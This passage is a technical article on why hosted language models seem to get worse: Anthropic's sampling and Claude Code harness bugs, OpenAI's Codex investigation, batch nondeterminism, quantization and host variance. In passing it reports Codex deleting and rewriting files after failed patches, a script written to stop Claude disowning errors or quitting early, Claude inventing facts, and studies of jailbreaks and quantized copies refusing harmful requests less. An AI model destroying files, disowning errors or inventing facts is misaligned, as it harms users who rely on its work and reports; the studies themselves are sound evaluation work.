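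In a simplified case, a sampler running at temperature 0 needs only one candidate token. Suppose the step that shortens the list of candidates works in bf16, where "mat" and "floor" tie, and keeps "floor" because it comes earlier in the vocabulary. The step that picks the winner works in fp32 and would choose "mat", but "mat" is no longer on the list. The extra precision in one step has made the result worse.

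By August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers had reduced the problem to a few lines of code and concluded that the compiler was behaving as designed. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and to handle tokens near the top-p threshold better. Because this seemed to fix the root cause, they also removed the December workaround, which turned out to have been hiding a different and worse bug. They deployed both changes on August 26.

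That bug was in an operation called approximate top-k. To apply top-p, the sampler has to find the most likely tokens, which is hard to do efficiently on a TPU. More than 95% of a TPU's computing capacity is in units that only multiply matrices and can't be used for sorting. Claude is also too big for one chip, so the tokens' scores are spread across dozens of chips, which have to coordinate to sort them. In *Faster Approx. Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) timed an exact top-k on a recent TPU, selecting the largest 2% of a model's activations. It took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that had produced the activations.

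Anthropic's account links the operation to a function in JAX, Google's numerical library, and to the algorithm designed for TPUs in *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022). The algorithm divides the scores into many bins and keeps only the largest score in each. It then sorts the remaining scores, a far shorter list, and returns the top k.

Mistakes happen when two of the true top k fall into the same bin, since only the larger survives. More bins mean fewer collisions. If $r$ is the average share of the true top k that the program should find, the number of bins it needs is roughly

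$$L \approx \frac{k-1}{1-r}$$

JAX sets $r$ to 0.95 by default, so for the top 40 tokens the formula gives about 780 bins. If tokens fall into bins at random, the 40th most likely token has about a 5% chance of sharing a bin with a more likely one and being dropped. For the second most likely token, the chance is about one in 780. The most likely token is never dropped, because it is the largest in whatever bin it lands in.

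That makes the shortcut reasonable for a language model. When it works correctly, it mainly drops tokens that the sampler would rarely have picked, and it never drops the most probable one. But a latent bug in XLA made the operation return completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations, so it could drop the most probable token too.

### What a missing token does to an answer

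The five tokens from earlier show how the bug differs from an ordinary approximation error. In this example, the sampler should keep the three most likely tokens at a temperature of 1.

| Token | Logit | Correct top three | "floor" lost in a shared bin | "mat" lost to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 66.5% | 84.4% | 0 |
| floor | 3 | 24.5% | 0 | 66.5% |
| sofa | 2 | 9.0% | 11.4% | 24.5% |
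| roof | 1 | 0 | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a fault removes "floor" from the candidates to complete "The cat sat on the", "mat" is still the most likely token and the sentence will probably come out the same. If "mat" is removed, every other token moves up one place and takes the probability of the one above it. The model may then write "The cat sat on the floor", which reads normally, so a reader would not suspect a fault.

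The damage is much greater where the model is nearly certain. If a line of code needs a closing bracket, and the bracket has a logit of 12 while the next four candidates have 4, 3, 2 and 1, the bracket's probability is 99.95%. If the sampler drops it, the runner-up goes from 0.03% to 64%, nearly 2,000 times its correct probability, and the program probably no longer runs. The bug would therefore do little harm to casual prose, where several words often work, and much more to code, arithmetic and exact quotation.

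It is unknown how often this happened, because Anthropic reported the share of traffic affected only for the routing bug. Even if only one token in a thousand were wrong, about a quarter of 300-token answers would contain an error. Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### A bug that moved when engineers looked at it

The top-k bug was unusually hard to track down. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's engineers found that the bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

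A compiler for such chips often fuses neighbouring operations into a single kernel, so that one operation's output passes to the next without being written to memory. If an engineer adds a line to print an intermediate value, the compiler may divide the program up differently and produce different machine code. Anthropic didn't say that fusion was responsible, but it would explain a fault that appeared or disappeared depending on the code around it. The fault also depended on batch size, which varies with other people's traffic, so it could come and go for users too.

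The engineers first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. Reports from Opus 3 users fitted the same pattern, so they rolled it back there on September 12. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back for that model too, as a precaution. The corruption and the misrouting were active on Sonnet 4 in the same weeks, so it may now be impossible to say how much of its trouble came from the top-k bug.

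A rollback alone would have restored the old workaround and left the compiler bug in place. Anthropic worked with the XLA team on the compiler itself. During the investigation, its engineers had also found that an exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so they used it to replace the approximate shortcut and moved some further steps to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The repaired sampler can differ slightly from the old one in which tokens it admits near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic advised that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting again.

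## How can the application around an unchanged model make it worse?

On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, this time about Claude Code. Three faults in the harness had each changed what it sent to the model. They also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic's servers had worked properly, and customers who called the API directly were unaffected.

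| | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force (2026) | March 4 to April 7 | March 26 to April 10 | April 16 to 20 |
| Aim | Shorter waits | Cheaper return to an idle session | Less text from Opus 4.7 |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Kind of fault | Deliberate tradeoff | Programming error | Instruction with a side effect |

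The first two overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was active from April 10 to 16. Users with different habits therefore ran into different problems in different weeks.

### Less thinking by default

Opus 4.6 launched in Claude Code in February with high reasoning effort as the default. Some users waited so long for an answer that the program seemed frozen, and the extra thinking used up their subscription allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default on March 4.

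Anthropic announced this change in its release notes, *claude-code v2.1.68*, which named medium as the new default for Max and Team subscribers using Opus 4.6. A dialog in the program explained why. The blog post *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) is wrong that no release notes mentioned the change, but many people still missed the news. On the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads the Claude Code team, defended medium as the best balance for most users. One person who replied had learned of the change only when the output "nosedived", and had lost about a day's work.

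A small drop in the average success rate can hide a large loss for a few people. Suppose medium effort makes no difference on 19 tasks out of 20 but cuts the success rate on the twentieth, a hard one, from 60% to 40%. The average falls by one percentage point, but someone who does only hard tasks like that one fails 50% more often.

Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. On April 7, Anthropic restored high as the default, and it now calls the March decision the wrong tradeoff. Opus 4.7 defaults to xhigh, an even higher level that Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to April 16. Opus 4.8 defaulted to high in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 22* (2026).

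### Losing the reasons for an edit

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model still has the reasons for its earlier edits. The server caches the conversation for a limited time, which is an hour for subscribers. A user who returns after that is charged for the whole conversation again. As an extreme case, Cherny described a 900,000-token session whose first message after the break would use a significant share of the user's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

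On March 26 Anthropic shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to send the API a single request to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. The cache would already have expired, so the shorter conversation would cost less to process. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept sending the request on every later turn.

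Suppose a programmer is working on a shop's payment system. The session below is invented, but the last column follows Anthropic's description.

| Turn | The user's request | Reasoning the model writes | Earlier reasoning it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop charging customers twice | A: retries lack an order number, so add one | None |
| 2 | Log every retry | B: log only the order number, because the full record contains card numbers | A |
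| | *The user leaves for 70 minutes* | | |
| 3 | Add a test | C: use a fake bank, because the real one is slow | B |
| 4 | Put more detail in the log | D: write the full record to the log | C |
| 5 | Update the manual too (sent while the model is still working on turn 4) | | None: D is gone as well |

Turn 3 goes as Anthropic planned, with A cleared once. At turn 4 the model should still have B, but B has been cleared too. The model can tell from the code it wrote at turn 2 that the log contains only an order number, but it no longer knows why. Logging the full record now looks like a sensible way to do what the user asked, and the card numbers end up in the log. At turn 5 a follow-up message arrives mid-task and starts a new turn, so the model loses even the reasoning behind its current work. It may read the same file again or make the same change twice. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition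 and odd choices of tool.

The bug also increased the processing that the change was supposed to reduce. A server can reuse its cached work only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one, so removing a block of reasoning from the middle of the conversation forces the server to process everything after it again. This added no extra work on the first turn after a break, when the cache was empty, but the bug repeated the removal on every turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than they expected. A second fault may have contributed. Until April 14, subscribers who had turned off usage reporting got a cache that lasted five minutes instead of an hour, according to Anthropic.

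Anthropic didn't publish the share of sessions in which the model lost its reasoning. A separate change to how Claude Code displays thinking happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so probably only a minority of command-line users encountered it.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic considers this an advantage on hard problems, but the extra text also uses more tokens. Anthropic took several measures to shorten the output, including adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. After weeks of testing without any sign of harm, Anthropic released the line with the new model on April 16.

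During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one, much as xAI had done with Grok's, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that a single line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew that line on April 20.

Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or explain whether 3% means percentage points. It also blamed the line only in combination with other prompt changes, which it didn't list. A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many is weak evidence, although chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the drop.

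Anthropic also didn't explain how a word limit makes code worse. One plausible reason is that the text a model writes between tool calls stays in the context and serves as notes. If the model can write only 25 words between reading a long error message and running its next command, it can't record much of what it found.

Some complaints continued after the fix. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic withdrew, so they may be other instructions that it never promised to remove. Other users complained that Claude Code passes parts of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only the detailed log shows it. The postmortem doesn't mention this. If they are right, a harness can also make a product worse by changing which model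 does the work, even if no model's weights change.

### An audit from the customer's side

About three weeks before the postmortem, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained on Claude Code's GitHub page that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering", as PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported. She attached an audit of 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls. She could audit them because Claude Code saves a transcript of every session on the user's computer.

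The audit's text is also online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted under the username benvanik (2026). It refers to the owner of the logs as Ben, so the logs probably came from someone on Laurenzo's team. Claude itself did the analysis and wrote the report.

| | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
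| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated the length of the model's thinking. Claude Code began omitting the thinking from saved transcripts on March 5 and was omitting all of it by March 12. Each thinking block still carried a signature, a string whose length had correlated closely with the length of the thinking (0.971) in the 7,146 blocks where both were available. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March.

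Some of these figures are weaker than they look:

- The good period is thin. Claude had deleted most of Ben's January logs, and the percentages in the table imply only about 1,200 edits before February 13, against more than 14,000 in each of the later periods.
- The work changed. Ben went from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to as many as ten or more in early March, spread across ten projects.
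- The model changed too. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the earliest sessions must have used an older model, and the audit doesn't separate its results by model.
- One number is doubtful. A script that Ben wrote to stop Claude from quitting early or disowning errors fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he wrote it in response to the decline, so the zero may only mean that it didn't exist yet. The report's daily counts add up to 176 and its categories to 149.

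### What Anthropic's answers explained

Cherny replied that hiding the thinking was "a UI-only change" that saved time by skipping the summaries users would otherwise see, and that it had no effect on how much the model thought. The audit's figures support this, since the estimated length of the thinking was about 560 characters just before it disappeared from the transcripts and about 600 afterwards. Cherny also suggested that the missing text had misled Claude when it analysed the transcripts. The figures don't support that, because the big drop in length came in February, when the transcripts were still complete.

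Cherny pointed to two changes to explain the February drop. The lower default effort can't be responsible because it came in March. The other change, adaptive thinking, arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to think on each turn instead of giving it a fixed budget.

A few hours later Cherny had better evidence from another user, who had sent in five transcripts recorded at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number for a payment service and a list of software packages, but it had been right on the turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny recommended switching adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. One person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon posted new failures. The caching bug was still active and may have caused some of them.

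The postmortem confirmed that the problem was real and that a model with less reasoning behaves much as the audit described. InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely match the three causes, but noted that Anthropic hadn't verified every claim. The dates match less well, because the audit's data ends on April 1, two weeks before the word limits and only six days after the caching bug began. The remaining cause is the lower default effort, but according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo told Cherny that her team had been running at maximum effort and that it hadn't helped. If so, the new default never applied to them. The steepest part of the decline in the audit remains unexplained. The new model, Ben's heavier workload and adaptive thinking, which isn't among the postmortem's three causes, could each account for some of it.

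The postmortem also didn't settle the suspicion that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The audit priced Ben's March usage at $42,121 on Amazon's cloud, against the $400 he paid for his subscriptions, and *The Claude Code Nerf* concludes that companies will inevitably cut back quietly on customers like him. Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. As in 2025, it denied degrading its models on purpose. The audit treated variation by time of day as a sign of rationing. Before March 8, the estimated thinking was about 10% longer outside working hours than during them. From March 8, it was shortest around 7 p.m. Pacific time and typically longer during working hours, although other users had reported that working hours were the worst. A model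 that chooses how long to think will also vary its thinking with the difficulty of the work, so the pattern could arise without rationing.

Outside estimates of the damage differ widely. The head of the security firm TrustedSec told Nolan that his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates. An independent daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed a normal status in early April.

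### OpenAI looks for one cause and finds several small ones

OpenAI had dealt with similar complaints half a year earlier, when users reported that Codex was getting worse in the weeks around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. The company's usage and main product figures showed no decline. According to Tibo, a team then spent a working week solely on proposing and testing possible causes. A better feedback command let the engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that had served it, and they sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

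The extra newlines, the older hardware and the sampling bug all turned up in this search. The hardware finding came from tests on each type of machine, with some support from a statistical model that related Codex's hourly user retention rate to software version, time of day, server cluster and other factors. The other findings concern the harness and how people used it.

The clearest example was compaction in OpenAI's Codex. When a session grows long, the model writes a summary to replace its history. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that performance falls as the number of compactions in a session rises. One reason was that Codex could summarise an earlier summary. If each summary kept 90% of the details that matter, 73% would survive three rounds and 59% would survive five. OpenAI changed the process to avoid summaries of summaries and added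 a warning that long conversations reduce accuracy. It did not publish the share of sessions affected or the size of the fall in performance.

Turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady, so people weren't obviously working in longer sessions. But they were connecting more external tools, and each tool's definition takes up room in the context window, so the window may have been filling sooner. OpenAI advised keeping setups minimal.

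The investigation also found two model behaviors that the harness made worse or failed to contain. Codex edits a file by applying a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, so the file could be lost if the user interrupted between the two steps. The model also reran slow commands with longer and longer time limits, which made Codex seem slower to users even though response times had improved overall.

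OpenAI ruled out several other suspects:

- Versions of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards performed equally well on a number of evaluations, and version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens.
- Neither web search nor two months of changes to the prompts had caused a regression.
- Codex was no more likely than before to start work in the wrong folder.
- Slow login checks could add 50 milliseconds to a request, too little for anyone to notice.

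Tibo concluded that real but small faults had combined with gradual shifts in how people used the product. That is plausible, but a search like this can rule out only the causes that somebody thought of.

### A bug the search missed

OpenAI missed at least one fault in Codex that was active throughout that investigation. Codex runs other programs on the user's computer, such as a test suite or a numerical calculation. Some of them use settings called environment variables to find the fast libraries they need. From version 0.43, released on October 1, 2025, Codex deleted these variables when it started. The programs still ran, but some used much slower routines.

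Fitch, an outside developer, traced the problem and reported it on January 8, 2026. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he timed one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11.3. He also mentions slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on a graphics chip, without giving timings. OpenAI fixed the bug within a day, thanked him in its release notes and confirmed that it had caused slowdowns of more than ten times. OpenAI's engineers explained in the note on the *fix* that they had added the deletion as a general security precaution, with no known threat in mind.

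The model received the same instructions and calculated correctly. Only the programs it launched were slow, so the bug didn't directly change any of the formula's four parts. Tibo's team had compared versions from before and after October 1 without noticing a difference, presumably because its evaluations didn't depend on those libraries.

Fitch's bug can't explain the original complaints, which began in September and came from far more people than the few with such setups. But it may explain some of the repeated attempts with longer time limits, which OpenAI attributed to the model's persistence. A program that takes eleven times as long is more likely to hit its time limit, so retrying with a longer limit may have been a reasonable response to a slowdown that Codex itself had caused.

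## How much can the same weights vary when nothing is broken?

Fitch could prove his bug by timing a calculation once, because the bug made it eleven times slower. Most complaints about a model are about subtler changes, such as code that seems a little sloppier than last week's. To judge a complaint like that, an engineer has to know how much the answers would have varied even if nothing were broken.

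### Why other people's requests can change an answer

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but their sums also depend on the order. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

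Answers vary because the size of the batch varies. The lab's engineers rejected the common theory that the cause is the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their parts of a long sum. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. When a server has plenty of requests, each core can do whole sums by itself. When it has few, the routine may divide one sum among several cores to keep them busy and then combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. Caching can have a similar effect, because some attention routines handle the cached part of a conversation separately from the new part. In blocks of 32 tokens, 128 new tokens fill four blocks, but 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, handled separately, take up five.

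Other requests affect the answer only through the size of the batch, not their content. A user can neither see nor control that size.

In September 2025 the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at temperature 0, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

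The engineers then replaced the addition routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The modified engine was slower. In a test on a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, even after some tuning, while the standard engine took 26. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang inference engine, has since built on this work to offer deterministic inference.

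Rounding can change a token only where the choice is close, as with the two tied scores in bf16. In tests on several GPUs, models and batch sizes, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved a lot. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that reasoning models vary most when the batch size or the GPU changes. This is probably because a long chain of reasoning contains many close choices, and a different word early on can change the rest of the argument.

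### The same file in six engines

Changing inference engines changes many routines at once. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on five popular engines and, as a reference, on Hugging Face's transformers library. They used the same GPU, 16-bit precision, prompts and temperature of 0 throughout, and sent one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K school maths problems that three of the models answered correctly.

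| Model | Reference | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 |

The choice of engine hardly matters for the two Qwen3 models on this test. For the DeepSeek model, the gap between the best and worst engines is 16.6 points, and most of it comes from one engine. Ollama also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about ten points. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to defaults in how an engine processes logits, which an operator can correct. The Ollama gap looks more like the result of a default than of drift, since llama.cpp loaded the same kind of model file and matched the reference.

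Individual answers also vary more than average scores show. Ollama and the reference disagreed on 27% of the DeepSeek model's maths answers, which is more than the gap between their scores because some answers went from wrong to right. The same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

### Quantized copies: a borderline case

Quantization only loosely counts as "the same weights". Nobody retrains the model, but a 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, which changes $w$ as well as $n$ in the formula. This section covers it because hosts usually sell the copy under the original's name, and because people who suspect a company of secretly weakening a model usually suspect quantization.

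At 8 bits, the loss of ability is mostly too small to measure. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), Kurtic and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models of three sizes and found that FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, reduced accuracy by less than the measurement noise. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compared FP8 with bf16 on 32 benchmarks. The FP8 copy did better on 17 and worse on 15, and averaged 0.06 percentage points higher.

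At 4 bits the loss becomes visible, especially in maths. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports losses of 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and up to about four points on GSM8K, a maths test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU when it ran in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. The MMLU loss was smaller than the uncertainty on each MMLU score, so it could be chance.

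But the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions about patients' records. The model scored 95.3% in bf16, 92.1% in 4 bits and only 65.1% in 8 bits. Another model with 70 billion weights fell from 94.8% to 11.2% in 8 bits. Using 8 bits is more precise than using 4 and shouldn't do more damage, so the particular 8-bit method, or its code, was probably at fault.

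Agents, which call tools over many steps, can also change in ways the final score doesn't show. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) ran bf16 and 4-bit versions of several models as customer-service agents with a simulated user. The share of calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% at bf16 to 38.3% at 4-bit, while the benchmark score barely changed. Almost all these calls named tools that the bf16 version had already invented. Quantization made an existing error more frequent, and models that seldom failed at bf16 were mostly unaffected.

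### Do quantized copies refuse less?

The evidence on safety is less settled. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held up or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with GPTQ, a popular quantization method. Seven of the nine used GPTQ or a similar method called AWQ. The llama.cpp engine's milder formats, from about 4 to 8 bits, changed refusal rates by less than three points. A language model judged the answers, and relabelling 11,470 of them with a stronger model confirmed all nine cases.

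Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original. In Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, fewer jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) worked on a 4-bit copy of the same model than on the original. The studies used different quantization methods and prompts, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

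Kaya's design is more useful here than the result, because it includes a measure of ordinary variation. Kaya tested three small chat models, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In one setting, the model was forced to begin its reply to a harmful request with eight tokens of a compliant answer. In the other, it received a jailbreak prompt and began its own reply. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the user had asked. Kaya also ran the forced-start test on 8-bit copies of the models, whose predictions on harmless text were almost the same as the originals'. The shifts below are in percentage points, and a plus sign means more compliance.

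| Model | 4-bit, forced start | 4-bit, jailbreaks | 8-bit, forced start | Verdicts that changed with the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | +0.7 | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −1.2 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −1.2 | 3.0% |

The 8-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B changed the verdict on one prompt in ten, but the overall rate moved by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error. Someone comparing the two versions on a handful of prompts would find several alarming examples, all of which could be misleading. Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall passed Kaya's main tests. Kaya's blind labelling by hand put the rise higher, at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.

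Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise of equal size, gave shifts that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them up or down changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs from one copy to the next. If that holds for larger models, there is no general answer to whether 4-bit quantization makes a model less safe, and each copy needs its own test.

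The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of precision. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at 16-bit precision refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of unethical medical requests, a spread larger than any change that quantization caused.

### One model, many hosts

Dozens of companies can serve the same open-weight model, so comparing their results is the closest thing to a public experiment on serving stacks. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found Kimi K2 so inconsistent across hosts that it published a verifier, described in its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The verifier sends a host a fixed set of requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

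vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts what happened when an engineer ran this check on vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. Out of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls. vLLM produced 218. The engineer found three faults:

- The prompt should end with a marker that opens the model's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only those options that a model's template openly declares, and Kimi's template hadn't declared this one. The prompt stopped after the user's message, so the model simply carried on writing text.
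- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser, the code that picks tool calls out of the model's text, expected labels such as "functions.search:2". If the model wrote "search:2", the parser failed and discarded the whole call.

The template faults changed $c$. The parser, like the filter, processes the answer after the model has generated it. After repairs on both sides, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 other calls still had the wrong format or named a tool that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting the sampler to the tools on offer, so part of Kimi's error-free record comes from the server, not the weights.

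Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many other poor results to users' own sampling settings, which the company now holds fixed for its thinking models. It also describes the gap between Moonshot's service and other hosts as widespread. That claim isn't sufficient evidence on its own, because Moonshot competes with those hosts and the document gives no scores for them.

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025. Within days, the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had tested it at 11 hosts on AIME, an American maths competition. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduced those results and an update from August 20. The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and uses a different test, which covers tool calling,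 hard questions and long documents. It gives each host's score as a share of the score the firm gets when it runs the official weights itself.

| Host | AIME, first results | AIME, August 20, 2025 | Share of reference, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
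| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | not tested | 83.3% | 78% |

Microsoft explained Azure's low score within days. An old version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium instead of high. The lowest score in the first round, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, so it wasn't serving the same weights. Amazon and Together AI later swapped places, though the change of test may explain some of the swap.

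Many of the causes are ordinary. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts cut answers off before the model has finished reasoning, and that on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the strictest limits reduced the score on hard questions by at least half. On gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, because they read and format tool calls differently. Hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly matched the reference.

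Epoch AI, a research institute, compared hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. On the model GLM-4.6, Together and Fireworks scored around 80% while two other hosts stayed below 40%, according to The Decoder. Some of that gap came from failed requests rather than worse answers. Epoch counted a request as a failure if the host still returned an error after three retries, and some hosts returned empty replies or refused requests because of traffic limits.

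Lower numerical precision seems to do less harm than its reputation suggests. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts and checks the tool calls they return, says it has seen no measurable harm to tool calling from quantization alone and that the parser is more often to blame (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*). It also found that the only host running DeepSeek 3.1 in 4 bits was competitive with the others (Clark, 2025, *Provider Variance*). However, OpenRouter's income depends on these hosts, and Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists quantization among the reasons a host may do badly on hard questions. Both could be right, since the 4-bit losses measured elsewhere were concentrated in long reasoning.

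Differences between hosts are also largest just after a model's release, when engines still need patches for its template and its way of calling tools. Several of these gaps were plainly bugs, so the distance between the best and worst host overstates how much a service varies when it is working properly. Measuring that normal variation requires repeated requests to a single host. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation was within hosts rather than between them. On the researchers' own hardware at temperature 0, every label was repeatable.

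### What counts as a regression

A fixed model's behaviour therefore varies by an amount that depends on what stays constant. The variation can be zero on one machine with a fixed batch and tens of points across hosts. A change counts as a regression only if it exceeds the variation that the same test shows when nothing has changed.

That spread is wider than people tend to expect. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It judged these differences to be within the noise, having seen similar variation without changing anything. The arithmetic agrees. If every answer had an independent 77% chance of being right, the standard deviation of a score on 198 questions would be

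$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 3 \text{ points}$$

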